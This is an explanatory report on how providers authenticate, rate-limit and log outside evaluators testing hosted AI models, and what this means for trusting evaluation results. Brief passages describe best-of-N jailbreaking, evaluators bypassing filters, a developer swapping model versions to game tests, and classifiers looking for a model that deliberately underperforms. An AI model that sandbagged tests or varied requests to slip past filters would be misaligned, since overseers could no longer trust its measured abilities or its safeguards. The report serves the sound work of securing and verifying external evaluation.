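# Access control and query logging for third-party evaluation of hosted AI models

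## Hosted models, outside evaluators and the controls between them

A hosted model is an AI model that runs on its provider's servers. Users send it text over a network and get text back. The model's weights, the billions of numbers produced by training and needed to run a copy, stay on the servers. The provider is usually the company that developed the model, but sometimes it is a cloud company.

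Outside organisations test these models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and test how well the safeguards hold. The evaluator might be a research organisation like METR, which measures how far AI systems can carry out long tasks, or a government body like the UK's AI Security Institute. Evaluators usually reach the model much as a paying customer does, through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the typical arrangement to date; evaluators have worked on internal systems inside developers' offices only since March 2026, and only briefly.

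The developer whose model is being evaluated also controls the conditions of the evaluation. It decides who may send queries, how many they may send, which outputs may leave its systems and what gets recorded.

### One request from end to end

Suppose an evaluator has 500 unpublished questions about breaking into computer networks. A script on the evaluator's machine puts the first question into a request, along with a credential (a secret string that identifies the account), the name of the model, and settings such as the maximum answer length. The script sends the encrypted request to the provider's gateway, the software that receives requests before they reach the model. An evaluation session consists of all the requests and responses in one agreed test, under one set of permissions and settings.

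Providers put the controls at the gateway because every request has to pass through it. The early checks below follow the order in Inventive HQ's *API Gateway Security*, a company's guide to web services in general. The later steps are specific to language models, and real systems vary.

1. The gateway decrypts the request, looks up the credential and establishes whose account it is. A bad credential ends the journey here.
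2. It compares the request with the account's permissions. An ordinary customer cannot reach an unreleased model, or a version without refusal training. An evaluator's account may have that permission.
3. It counts. Each account has a quota of requests or of tokens (the units of text that a language model reads and writes, a few characters long on average), per minute or in total. A request over the quota comes back as an error.
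4. Filters may scan the question for forbidden content. An evaluator often needs these off, since a blocked question measures the filter and not the model.
5. The model computes an answer.
6. The output export limit applies. Software removes or shortens whatever this account may not receive.
7. The request log gets its entry: who sent what, when, with which settings, and what came back.

Apart from the model itself, little of this is specific to AI. *Guidelines for API Protection for Cloud-Native Systems* (Chandramouli and Butcher, 2025), published by the US standards institute NIST, recommends protections both before an interface goes live and while it is running. Akto, a security vendor, lists among these protections rate limits by user, network address or application, and logs of all interactions, which would include requests that fail the first check.

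How the model computes its answer determines what the output limit can withhold. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score $z_i$, called a logit. Software turns the scores into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, draws one token according to them, adds it to the text and repeats. The log probability of a token is $\log p_i$. The server already computes these numbers to write the answer, so the provider chooses whether to pass them on.

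The evaluator sees a response and how long it took to arrive. If the response names the model that produced it, that name is text the provider's software put there.

### Three depths of access

An interface can let evaluators do much more than send a model questions and read its answers. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into three levels. Each level specifies what the evaluator can do with the model, what the developer discloses about it, and how much time the evaluator has.

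| Level | What the evaluator can reach | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Queries and outputs, including the chain of thought; versions without refusal training; filters on or off | Minimal, such as the system prompt and a list of safety measures | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 (grey-box) | Also log probabilities, sampling settings, fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, the filters' responses | Substantial, such as the methods behind the developer's own tests | At least 20 business days |
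| AL3 (white-box) | Also activations, gradients and all logits; fine-tuning with a custom training objective | Comprehensive, such as full internal test reports and the make-up of the training data | More than 20 business days |

At AL1 an evaluator can put the network-intrusion questions to a version of the model without refusal training and read its chain of thought, the reasoning that the model writes out before its answer. That helps to tell a model that cannot do the task from one that declines to. (Usage differs slightly here: Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, put the raw chain of thought at AL2.)

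AL2 adds log probabilities, which can greatly reduce the number of requests an evaluator needs. Suppose a model gets a multiple-choice question right 70% of the time. With text alone, the evaluator has to estimate that rate by asking the question repeatedly. The standard error of the estimate is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, or about 14 percentage points after 10 attempts and nearly 5 after 100. With log probabilities, one request gives the 70% directly, provided the model answers at once. If it reasons at length first, each run of reasoning may lead to a different probability, so the evaluator still has to sample repeatedly. Withholding log probabilities therefore makes a quota more restrictive, because the evaluator needs many more requests and reaches the limit sooner. AL2 also allows a test that uses fine-tuning, which means further training on a small set of examples. The evaluator trains the model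 on a few examples of a task it refuses or does badly, to see whether it already had the ability.

AL3 gives evaluators access to the model's internal computation, including its activations and gradients. Activations are the intermediate numbers inside the model as it processes a text, and gradients show how a result would change if those numbers, or the weights, changed slightly. An evaluator could train a small classifier on activations to look for signs that a model is deliberately underperforming on a test. When Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026, no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model. They thought AL2 was "clearly within reach", though many evaluations give evaluators less than AL2, especially less time.

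### Why developers lend the tool and keep the weights

An evaluator with the model's weights on its own machines would need almost none of these controls. It could inspect the whole model, run as many queries as it could pay for, and keep those queries private. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) explains why a developer might refuse to share the weights, and introduces the term "structured access" for the alternative, controlled access to a hosted model.

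Shevlane starts from the idea that a trained model is both information and a tool. It is a file that people can inspect, copy and share, and on the right computer it can write an essay or classify social media posts. Structured access lets people use the model without giving them the information needed to rebuild it.

On this argument, publishing only the harmless part of the information does not work because a model has no harmless part that can be separated from the rest. Shevlane gives the example of DialoGPT, a chatbot that its makers at Microsoft released without the last piece of code that produces text because they worried about offensive outputs. The chatbot was unusable without that code, but users who found a substitute online had the whole system. Disclosure also cannot be undone, and recipients pass files on. Hurel and colleagues recount that Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved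 researchers in 2023 and the full weights ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

A developer that hosts a model on a server can still change what users may do with it. It can require a login, impose a quota, monitor use, rewrite the rules, and withdraw a capability that turns out to be harmful. Shevlane calls these use controls. The developer also needs controls on modification and reproduction, or users will train the safety features away or build a copy without them. A quota also limits reproduction, since a user who collects enough answers can train a new model on them.

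This arrangement concentrates power in the developer's hands, an objection Shevlane discusses at length. Shevlane replies that open release lets each user run the model as they like but gives them no say in how others run it. In 2022, Shevlane proposed that governments or civil society bodies could instead set the access rules, including a minimum for outside researchers. Some of this has since become policy. Charnock, Williams and colleagues cite the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which calls for qualified independent evaluators to test signatories' models, and an Illinois bill, SB 315, which requires large developers to retain an outside auditor every year. But the Code doesn't define the "appropriate" access it calls for, which is why the three access levels were drawn up.

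Structured access also has a weakness when the user is an evaluator. It is designed to guard against the user and depends on trusting the developer, but evaluators exist in large part because outsiders would rather not rely on the developer's own claims.

### What each party stands to lose

Developers worry that outside evaluation could let something valuable or dangerous get out, and Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues describe four ways this could happen. An evaluator could use log probabilities to work out architectural details, such as the width of the model's internal layers. A malicious evaluator could use a version without refusal training for an actual cyberattack. Notes on how to bypass a filter would help attackers if they leaked. An evaluator who works for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues consider leaks unlikely and expect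 contracts, expiring accounts and audit trails to contain the risk. That seems plausible, but they base this judgement on practice in other industries, not on a measured rate of leaks.

Evaluators also have confidential information to protect, though this gets much less attention. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) gives test questions as its first example. Every question sent through a developer's API reaches the developer's machines in readable form. If a question ends up in training data, the next model may already have seen it. The makers of ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, responded by keeping a separate "semi-private" set for testing commercial models, so that they never send their fully private set to a developer's servers.

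Even the method of a test can be worth hiding from the developer. Bucknall and colleagues recall the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software used steering position, speed, running time and air pressure to detect that a car was being tested, and changed the emission controls accordingly. An AI developer could cheat more easily, since it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the model. It could serve one version to the evaluator and another to the public, which is called model substitution. It would have a motive to do this if its most marketable version did not score best on the tests.

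A developer that hosts a model can also end an evaluation by revoking the evaluator's access. Shevlane counts revocation among the strengths of hosting, and it is one when a user turns out to be a criminal. But the developer can use the same power against an evaluator whose findings are unwelcome. Bucknall and colleagues note that where evaluation rests on voluntary agreements, a developer that dislikes the terms can withdraw without consequence.

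They also express the conflict in set notation. Let $P_M$ be what the model's owner wants to keep private and $R_M$ what the owner requires from the evaluator. Let $P_E$ and $R_E$ be what the evaluator wants to keep private and what it requires from the owner. A mutual privacy problem exists when $P_M \cap R_E$ and $P_E \cap R_M$ are both non-empty. Log probabilities belong in the first overlap. Test questions belong in the second, though this is less obvious because the owner has no direct need to read them. The owner does need assurance that the evaluator is staying within the agreed bounds. The easiest way to get it is to monitor the evaluator's queries, so the request log that protects the owner also exposes the test questions.

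One argument for having the developer watch is that it knows its model best. Anthropic made roughly this point after an early audit by METR (then called ARC), saying it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues accept that there is a trade-off, but they prefer to give the evaluator more access and more information about the model. To keep the evaluator independent, they would tolerate some rediscovery of what the developer already knew.

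The public is in the weakest position because it gets only a report. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe access under one-off contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see, and say developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. A typical finding might be that, in three weeks of testing through an API, the model gave no reliable help with novel cyberattacks. To rely on that finding, a reader has to assume that the API served the named model, that no filter left on by mistake blocked half the questions, and that the quota was large enough for a serious attempt.

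### Exists, works, can be checked

Zero data retention is an agreement under which the provider does not store prompts and outputs after answering. "The evaluator had zero data retention" can mean any of three things, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

A contract or a page of documentation can show that the provider offers a control, and perhaps that a particular evaluator signed up for it.

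Testing whether a control works against an adversary requires someone to try to defeat it, and who that is depends on the control. Quotas and output limits guard against users, so the test is whether a determined user can still extract what the provider is protecting. Promises about retention and model identity guard against the provider, or against an insider or intruder on its systems, and an outsider cannot easily stage that kind of attack.

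To verify that a control applied in a particular session, an outsider needs evidence from that session; general good conduct is not enough. Brundage and colleagues make a related distinction in their AI Assurance Levels, which grade confidence in an audit's conclusions and are separate from the access levels above. Audits at the two lower levels can catch honest mistakes, such as a test of the wrong configuration, but are less likely to catch a company that is trying to deceive. The two higher levels are meant to detect deception, but in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues considered neither feasible yet.

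How easily an evaluator can check a control does not show how well it works. An evaluator can confirm a quota in a minute by exceeding it, but this test does not show whether the quota would stop a thief with fifty accounts. With zero data retention, the provider may delete everything as promised, but an evaluator cannot confirm this by querying the model, because a server that kept a copy can return the same answer.

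## What provider documents show about authentication and quotas

Providers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon document authentication and quotas thoroughly, because customers need to understand both before their programs can connect. This documentation is written for customers in general and doesn't show which settings a particular evaluator received.

### How the gateway establishes who is calling

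The simplest credential is an API key, a secret string that a customer creates on the provider's website. It proves only that the caller knows the string. Programmers sometimes leave keys in shared code or chat messages, and requests from someone who found one there look just like the evaluator's own.

With short-lived tokens, the evaluator doesn't have to store such a secret. The arrangement depends on an identity provider, a service that vouches for people and programs when they log in. Many identity providers follow a standard called OpenID Connect (OIDC). OpenAI and Anthropic both accept OIDC logins under the name "workload identity federation", a workload being a program that runs unattended. An administrator at the evaluator registers the identity provider, creates a service account (an identity for a program instead of a person), and writes a rule that connects the two. OpenAI's *Workload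 identity federation* and Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation*, both in versions from November 2026, then set out almost the same sequence:

1. The evaluator's program asks the identity provider for an identity token, a signed statement of which program is running and where.
2. The program sends this statement to the model provider.
3. The model provider checks the signature against the identity provider's public keys, and checks that the statement is current and names the right recipient.
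4. It compares the details in the statement with the administrator's rule.
5. If they match, it issues an access token, which the program sends with its requests in place of an API key.

The rule can be very specific. OpenAI gives the example of a program that runs on GitHub, a site for storing and running code. The program gets a token only if GitHub issued the statement, the code comes from one named repository, and the program is running the main version of that code rather than, say, a colleague's experimental version. If two rules match the same request, OpenAI refuses it rather than combining their permissions.

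The access token works like a temporary API key. In OpenAI's *Workload identity token exchange*, it lasts at most one hour and expires no later than the identity token exchanged for it. Anthropic lets the administrator set a lifetime from one minute to 24 hours, but caps it at twice the identity token's remaining lifetime. An identity token with ten minutes left therefore gives at most ten minutes of access at OpenAI and twenty at Anthropic. By default, Anthropic also rejects an identity token if it has seen the serial number before, so someone who copies a token after its first use cannot exchange it for an access token.

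Federation moves the risk of theft to an earlier step. Anthropic warns in *Authentication*, as of 22 November 2026, that a permanent secret further up the chain can undermine federation. An example would be a stored cloud credential that can request identity tokens.

OpenAI also accepts a certificate in place of an identity token, through mutual TLS. TLS is the protocol that encrypts web traffic. Normally only the server shows a certificate, a file that ties a name to a public key. In mutual TLS the client shows one too, and signs part of the connection set-up with the matching private key, which never crosses the network. The program must then show an accepted certificate again with each API request. OpenAI checks the certificate and the access token separately, so a thief with a stolen token also needs an accepted certificate, though not necessarily the one used to obtain the token. During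 the exchange OpenAI does not check whether the certificate's issuer has revoked it, so an evaluator that loses a private key has to disable the rule or change the trusted certificates in its OpenAI account.

With an address allowlist, the gateway accepts any of these credentials only from listed network addresses. Anthropic recommends an allowlist to limit where a leaked key works, and OpenAI applies a customer's allowlist to short-lived tokens too.

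Hardware keys are small devices that protect staff logins by signing a challenge from the website, so an attacker who captures a password through a fake login page still can't log in. This matters because anyone with access to the provider's console may be able to create new API keys. Anthropic advises customers to combine federation with multi-factor authentication at the identity provider, and a hardware key can serve as the second factor.

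| Credential or check | What it proves | What happens after a theft |
|---|---|---|
| API key | The caller knows a secret | The thief can use it until it expires or someone disables it |
| Short-lived token | An identity provider recently vouched for the program | The thief has minutes or hours |
| Mutual TLS | The caller holds a private key | The certificate alone is useless; the private key lets the thief pose as the program |
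| Address allowlist | The request comes from a listed network | A stolen key fails elsewhere, but works from a hijacked machine inside the network |
| Hardware key | The person logging in has the device | The thief needs the device, and often its PIN; API keys that already exist get no protection |

### Scope, expiry and revocation

A credential can also be too broad or last too long. Hurel and colleagues include stolen credentials and persistent access among seven security risks of outside evaluation. Their principles include time limits and least privilege, which means giving an account only the permissions its task needs. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) also lists time-bounded, rate-limited access as an option for auditors who handle sensitive information.

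OpenAI organises access by project. A service account belongs to one project, and the rule that connects a program to the account can narrow the account's permissions but can't widen them. Whoever manages the project can also restrict which models it may use, so an evaluation could have its own project with permission for one model. The evaluator can test the restriction by requesting a different model, which should fail with a "model not found" error. The error wouldn't prove that the restriction was the cause, since a model may also be missing because it was retired or because of a data-retention setting, according to OpenAI's rate-limit guide.

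Anthropic's equivalent of a project is a workspace, and a customer can create a key that works in only one. If someone uses a key to request a workspace it can't access, Anthropic returns the same error as for a workspace that doesn't exist. Someone who steals a key therefore can't use the error messages to find out what else the evaluator is working on.

Anthropic keys can be set to expire after three hours, one day, seven days, 30 days or a custom period, or never to expire. An organisation can set a maximum lifetime, which removes the "never" option. The 30-day setting is just long enough to cover the 20 business days that Charnock and colleagues recommend as a minimum for an evaluation. Nobody can extend a key's lifetime once it is created, so if the evaluation overruns, the evaluator has to create a new key. An administrator can disable a key, which is reversible, or delete it permanently.

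Anthropic's personal keys stop working when their owner leaves the organisation, but its older workspace keys are not tied to a person and keep working. A former employee with a copy of a workspace key could continue to query the model until the key expired or someone deleted it.

Sharing a key also makes misuse harder to trace. Suppose five researchers at an evaluator share a key, and someone uses it to get help with a real cyberattack. The request log links the attack to the shared account. From the account name alone, neither the provider nor the evaluator can tell whether one of the five was responsible or an outsider had a copy of the key, and disabling it cuts off all five. If the key was issued to one researcher, the log will point to that person, who may not have been involved.

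Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* presents service accounts as the alternative, with a separate identity and audit trail for each workload. But a service account identifies a program, so if all five researchers start jobs through the same program, the evaluator still needs its own record of who started each job, or a separate service account for each person.

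Quotas don't distinguish between the five either. OpenAI applies its rate limits to organisations and projects, and describes them in *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors* as "not individual user allowances", so one researcher's faulty script can use up the allowance for everybody.

### The token bucket

Once the gateway knows the account, it checks the quota. Anthropic uses a method called the token bucket, according to Anthropic's *Rate limits* as of 1 December 2026. The bucket holds an allowance of up to $C$ tokens and refills at a steady rate $r$. When a request arrives, the gateway works out how much has flowed in during the time $\Delta t$ since the last update:

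$$L_{\text{new}} = \min(C,\; L_{\text{old}} + r\,\Delta t)$$

The gateway accepts the request if the amount it would use is at most $L_{\text{new}}$, then subtracts that amount from the level. The level can't rise above $C$, so an evaluator that sends nothing all weekend starts Monday with just one full bucket.

For example, a bucket might hold 400,000 tokens and refill at 400,000 a minute, the same rate as Anthropic's lowest standard limit for output from its model Claude Opus 5.5 on that date. If an evaluator's script sends 50 requests at once, each using 20,000 tokens, the first 20 empty the bucket. The bucket then gains 20,000 tokens every three seconds, so the other 30 requests can pass one at a time, the last after 90 seconds.

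This assumes that the script retries at the right times. The gateway typically rejects a request over the limit with error 429, the standard web code for "too many requests", and leaves the retry to the caller. If all 30 rejected requests are resent together after three seconds, one passes and 29 fail again. At OpenAI, failed requests also count towards the per-minute limit, so a script that keeps retrying can keep itself blocked. OpenAI recommends waiting longer before each retry and adding a small random delay so that the retries spread out.

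An evaluator can't tell from a published rate how large a burst will get through. In the first minute of the example, 40 requests pass, using 800,000 tokens, twice the nominal limit. With the same refill rate but a capacity of only 20,000 tokens, one request would pass at once and the last of the 50 would wait 147 seconds. Anthropic notes that it might enforce a limit in this stricter way, treating 60 requests a minute as one request per second.

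Both companies also restrict how quickly traffic may grow. Anthropic's ramp limit for each model is the organisation's recent peak usage per minute plus a fixed step, so a request can fail even when the account is under its other limits. OpenAI's rule of thumb is that customers should increase traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes once they exceed a million input tokens a minute. Growing from one million to five million tokens a minute at that pace takes about an hour. Evaluators are likely to reach these limits more often than business customers with steady traffic, because they may send nothing for days and then run a whole test at once.

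### Charging for an answer of unknown length

In the example, each request was known in advance to use 20,000 tokens. In practice, the gateway can estimate the length of the question, but nobody knows how long the answer will be until the model has finished. Token use is even harder to predict for models that reason at length before they answer.

One solution is for the gateway to reserve the most tokens a request could use, then return any that are left over. If the evaluator allows answers of up to 19,000 tokens to questions of 1,000, the gateway reserves 20,000 per request. When an answer takes only 2,000, it returns 17,000. This keeps the account within its limit, but it also rejects requests that would have fitted. If every answer took 2,000 tokens, all 50 requests would use only 150,000 in total, yet the gateway would admit only 20 of them.

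For each request, OpenAI deducts from the caller's quota either the maximum answer length the caller has set or an estimate based on the number of characters in the request, whichever is larger. It advises customers to set the maximum close to the length they expect. Its guide does not mention returning unused quota when an answer is shorter.

Anthropic estimates input tokens at the start of a request and corrects the estimate during the request. It reserves nothing for output and counts output tokens as the model produces them, so a high output maximum has no effect on the limit. The drawback is that a gateway using this method can admit 50 requests that look small, and all 50 can then produce long answers.

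The same script can therefore run at different speeds at OpenAI and Anthropic, even with the same nominal limit. Setting a high maximum output length to avoid cutting off the model's reasoning uses more of an evaluator's quota at OpenAI but not at Anthropic.

A large gateway also runs on many servers, which all need to use the same bucket level. If ten servers each kept a full bucket for the same account, a customer who spread requests across them could use ten times the limit. If each kept a tenth, a customer whose requests all landed on one server would get only a tenth of the allowance. The usual solution is a shared counter in a fast database. The check and the subtraction have to happen in one indivisible step, because otherwise two servers can both read a balance of 20,000 tokens and each admit a request for 20,000.

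A shared counter adds a short network trip to every request. To avoid some of these trips, a server can take a block of, say, 50,000 tokens from the central bucket and use it locally. The count is then slightly out of date, and a server with little traffic may leave some of its allowance unused. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic explains in its rate-limit guide how it tracks usage across servers. Anthropic does say that its limits are maximums, not guaranteed minimums, so an evaluator can't count on receiving the full published rate.

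### Rate, total and spending limits

A rate limit controls speed but still allows heavy use over time. At 400,000 tokens a minute, a program running nonstop could collect about 17 billion tokens in 30 days. A total limit caps use over a day, a month or a whole evaluation, and may matter more than a rate limit for preventing someone from copying the model. A spending limit caps use in money, so the same limit allows fewer requests to an expensive model than to a cheap one.

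A customer reaches a rate limit as soon as any one count runs out. In OpenAI's example, an account is allowed 20 requests and 150,000 tokens a minute, so twenty requests of 100 tokens each use up the request limit and leave nearly all the tokens unused. Anthropic counts requests, input tokens and output tokens separately. It doesn't count input that it has already processed and cached, so 500 questions that all begin with the same long instructions can use much less of the quota than their length suggests. A customer with a limit of two million input tokens a minute could send ten million if 80% of them came from the cache.

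On 1 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 shared a limit at Anthropic, so an evaluator comparing the two could not run both at full speed. Batch processing, where the customer submits many requests and collects the answers later, has separate limits at both companies. Anthropic accepts up to 100,000 requests in one batch and exempts batches from its ramp limits. Batch processing suits a fixed list of questions, but not a test in which each question depends on the previous answer.

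A rate limit delays an evaluator by seconds or minutes, but a spending limit can stop its work for weeks. Anthropic caps monthly spending at \$500, \$1,000 or \$200,000 on its three standard tiers, and an organisation that reaches its cap loses access until the first of the next month unless it obtains a higher limit. The resulting error has the same code as a rate-limit error, 429, but doesn't give a waiting time, and a script that keeps retrying will fail until access resumes. OpenAI distinguishes the monthly limit it approves for an organisation from any lower limits that customers set for themselves.

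### Documented features and limits in 2026

The evidence on Google and Amazon comes from *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a study of ways to control AI models while they are in use. Ansari archived the documentation of four providers on 22 May 2026. The Google entries cover Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for AI models. The Amazon entries, which Ansari examined in less detail, cover Bedrock, where Amazon Web Services (AWS) hosts models from other companies.

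| Provider | Who can reach what | Quotas | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Projects, service accounts, model permissions for each project | Requests and tokens per minute and per day; approved monthly usage | 26–27 November 2026 |
| Anthropic | Workspaces; personal and service-account keys | Requests, input tokens and output tokens per minute; growth of traffic; monthly spending | 22 November–1 December 2026 |
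| Google Vertex AI | Permissions for each project and resource; a consent step for some advanced models | A separate quota for each measure, such as 1,000 requests a minute for its code sandbox | 22 May 2026 |
| AWS Bedrock | Permissions for each account and role | Quotas for each region and model, which customers can ask to adjust | 22 May 2026 |

Rate limits change quickly. In May, according to Ansari, Anthropic's lowest tier allowed 50 requests and 30,000 input tokens a minute. By December, its lowest standard limits for Claude Opus 5.5 were 4,000 requests and two million input tokens a minute, and its highest were 13,000 requests and ten million tokens. New customers may start below these limits in the Evaluation tier, whose name does not refer to safety evaluation. OpenAI's *Rate limits*, in a version from 26 September 2026, still listed a free tier and five paid ones, with monthly limits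 from \$100 to \$200,000. Two months later, OpenAI had replaced the five paid tiers with three, called Build, Launch and Grow, and the new guide gave no dollar figures for them.

A report that says only "standard API access" doesn't tell the reader what quota the evaluator had. OpenAI and Anthropic can both return the current limit and the remaining allowance with each response. Saving these values takes little effort and gives a dated record of the quota during the session, although the provider's software writes them. Quota rules can also depend on where the customer buys access. AWS sells access to Anthropic's own platform, and according to AWS's *Rate limits*, customers who buy it this way do not move up to higher tiers automatically, whereas those who buy from Anthropic directly do.

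### Ansari's feasibility ratings

Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, rated the readiness of 20 mechanisms for governing models in use: six for monitoring, seven for verification and seven for enforcement. Fifteen received the top rating, "currently deployable", including account identification with request tracing, access control for each customer, and rate limits. Two were "near-term", or roughly two to three years away, two needed five to ten years of research, and one was speculative.

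"Deployable" here means only that at least one major provider runs the underlying technology commercially. The technology may still be easy to defeat or inadequate for a regulator. With account identification, for example, a provider can match a request to an account without having verified the account holder's identity, which a bank would have to do.

The ratings are one person's reading of vendor documentation, with a modest check. A second rater independently scored seven of the 20 mechanisms, chosen at random, and agreed on five. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

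$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement, 5/7 or about 0.71, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Ansari reports an unweighted kappa of 0.53, which implies a $p_e$ of about 0.39. Weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, is higher at 0.74 because both disagreements were by a single step. Ansari chose the weighted version in advance, but warns against drawing strong conclusions from a sample of seven. The second rater was more cautious in both disagreements, and adopting those two ratings would reduce the count of deployable mechanisms from fifteen to thirteen.

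Ansari's more important finding for evaluators is that these ratings assume the deployer (whoever runs the model) applies the controls honestly and reports truthfully. Ansari tested this assumption by rating each mechanism against four kinds of adversary (the developer, the deployer, the user, and someone who fine-tunes the model), each with low, medium or high capability. Thirteen of the 20 mechanisms were adequate against a user with low capability, but none were adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state. Account tracing, access control and rate limits were adequate against a deployer only if it had low capability.

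For a hosted model, the deployer is the provider. Ansari considers rate limits partly effective against the strongest deployer, arguing that even a state running its own copies would need a commercial platform to reach commercial scale. That argument does not apply to a provider that owns the gateway, because it can change the evaluator's quota, or its own, at any time.

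## What request logs record, who can read them and how they are protected

A provider that can change an evaluator's quota at any time can also change the filters or the model version during a test. The request log should show whether it did, but the provider of a hosted model writes and stores that log and decides who reads it.

### What an entry has to contain

This invented log entry covers one question from the evaluator's test of 500 network-intrusion questions. It has the fields a reviewer would need to reconstruct the test months later.

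| Field | Invented value | Why a reviewer needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Caller | Service account "intrusion-test" | Separates the evaluator's requests from anyone else's |
| Time | 18 November 2026, 14:02:07 UTC; the answer took 41 seconds | Puts requests in order and dates any change during the test |
| Model version | "example-2026-11-02", requested as "example-latest" | Identifies the model that the result describes |
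| System prompt | "Use only the tools provided." | Standing instructions can affect every answer |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 1.0; at most 19,000 tokens | A low token limit can cut off an answer before it succeeds |
| Filters active | Cyberattack filter off | Distinguishes a blocked question from a refusal by the model |
| Input | "Question 217: find the flaw in this login program." | Shows what the evaluator asked |
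| Output | "The program checks only the first eight characters." | Lets a second person score the answer |
| Tool calls | Three runs of a code sandbox; the third timed out | Distinguishes a model's mistake from a broken tool |
| Errors | One rejection, code 429, nine seconds earlier | Keeps failed requests from counting as wrong answers |

Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. The software divides the token scores $z_i$ by the temperature before computing probabilities. At a temperature of 1, running the same request again will usually produce different text, so a reviewer can't regenerate the output from the settings and needs a stored copy.

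The evaluator's own script can record what it sent, what came back and when. Only the provider knows which version a general name such as "example-latest" pointed to that day, which filters ran, and whether its software put extra instructions before the evaluator's. Dated names, such as OpenAI's "gpt-5.5-2026-04-23", help identify the version, whereas a general name can point to a new version overnight.

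### Full content, metadata or hashes

A provider can leave the text out of its logs and keep only metadata, meaning the caller, times, lengths, settings and errors. It can also store a hash of the text alongside the metadata. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data of any length, and the common hash function SHA-256 produces one that is 256 bits long. The same text always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different texts with the same SHA-256 hash.

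| What the log keeps | What a reviewer can establish | What a reader of the log learns about the test |
|---|---|---|
| Full content | Every question and answer, and whether the scoring was right | Everything |
| Metadata only | Who used which model, when, how much and with which filters | Timing, lengths and perhaps topic labels |
| Metadata and hashes | Also whether a transcript produced later matches the session | The same as with metadata, plus any text the reader can guess |

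An evaluator might report that the model refused 212 of the 500 questions. If the log stores full content, a reviewer can recount the refusals. If it stores only metadata, the reviewer might see that 212 answers were very short, which fits the report but doesn't prove it. If it stores hashes, the evaluator hands over its transcripts, and the reviewer hashes each one, compares it with the log and then recounts the refusals. This only works while someone still has the text, because nobody can recover a long answer from its hash.

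Hashing alone does not reliably hide short or predictable text. Anyone who suspects that a question came from a public list of 10,000 can hash all 10,000 in well under a second and look for a match. The usual remedy is to hash the text together with a long random number $r$, so that the log stores $H(r \,\|\, \text{text})$, where $\|$ means joining two pieces of data. The evaluator keeps $r$ secret and reveals it only if it has to prove what the text was.

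Anthropic already uses hashes without content in a debugging feature called "cache diagnostics". According to the November 2026 version of Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the feature briefly keeps a fingerprint of hashes and estimated token counts to compare one request with the next, and stores neither prompts nor outputs. This shows that a provider can make this kind of record on a live service, although the feature was not built as an audit log.

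### Why providers want the text

Hashes do little to help catch misuse. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping that one gets through. Each variation has a completely different hash, and a filter that sees one request at a time may miss the pattern. Anthropic says it needs to keep prompts and outputs for a while and analyse them together. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) makes much the same case and also cites attackers who coordinate across accounts or disguise threats as routine research.

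An evaluator that tests safeguards sends hundreds of variations of forbidden requests. Unless the evaluator and the provider arrange an exemption, automated systems are likely to flag its session, and flagged text gets less protection. Anthropic may keep flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years, even for customers with zero data retention. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* allows it to keep the scores its classifiers assign for up to seven years.

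The evaluator wants its questions kept private and out of training data. A log of full content stores those questions alongside answers from a model without refusal training, which would be useful to a thief. Hurel and colleagues list accidental exposure as a risk and data minimisation (collecting no more than the task requires) as a principle. Ansari points out that monitoring individual queries affects users' privacy much more directly than monitoring training runs does.

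The providers make fairly strong promises not to train on customers' data. OpenAI has not trained on API data since March 2023 unless the customer opts in, and Anthropic promises not to train on retained data without express permission. Google's *Abuse monitoring*, last updated in April 2026, makes an exception for models "used specifically for policy enforcement", which Google may train on logged Gemini API data. An evaluator's attacks on a filter could therefore help train the next filter, which would perform better on the same test than against new attacks.

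Customers can also disclose their questions by accident. Google's *Data logging and sharing* describes logs that belong to the customer and are separate from those kept for abuse monitoring. These logs are on by default for some calls, including one common type in projects created from 26 October 2026. They are private until the customer chooses to share them, but Google warns that human reviewers may then read them and that it may use them to improve its models. If a customer presses a feedback button or sends a bug report to Anthropic, Anthropic retains the associated data for five years.

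### Retention periods and zero data retention

The standard terms below are from November 2026, except for the Gemini API's, which are from April, and Anthropic's 30-day rule, which is undated. An evaluator may have negotiated different terms.

| Service | Prompts and outputs, by default | Ways to avoid retention |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days in abuse-monitoring logs | Zero data retention, with approval |
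| Anthropic API, most models | Deletion within 30 days | Zero data retention, with approval |
| Anthropic API, "Covered Models" | At least 30 days | Only with Anthropic's express authorisation |
| Google Gemini API | 55 days | None in the abuse-monitoring policy |
| Google Cloud, most Google models | Up to 90 days for prompts in suspicious activity | Customers with a Master Agreement are exempt by default |
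| Google Cloud, "Advanced AI" models from Anthropic and OpenAI | Up to 30 days | Approved projects, for some models |

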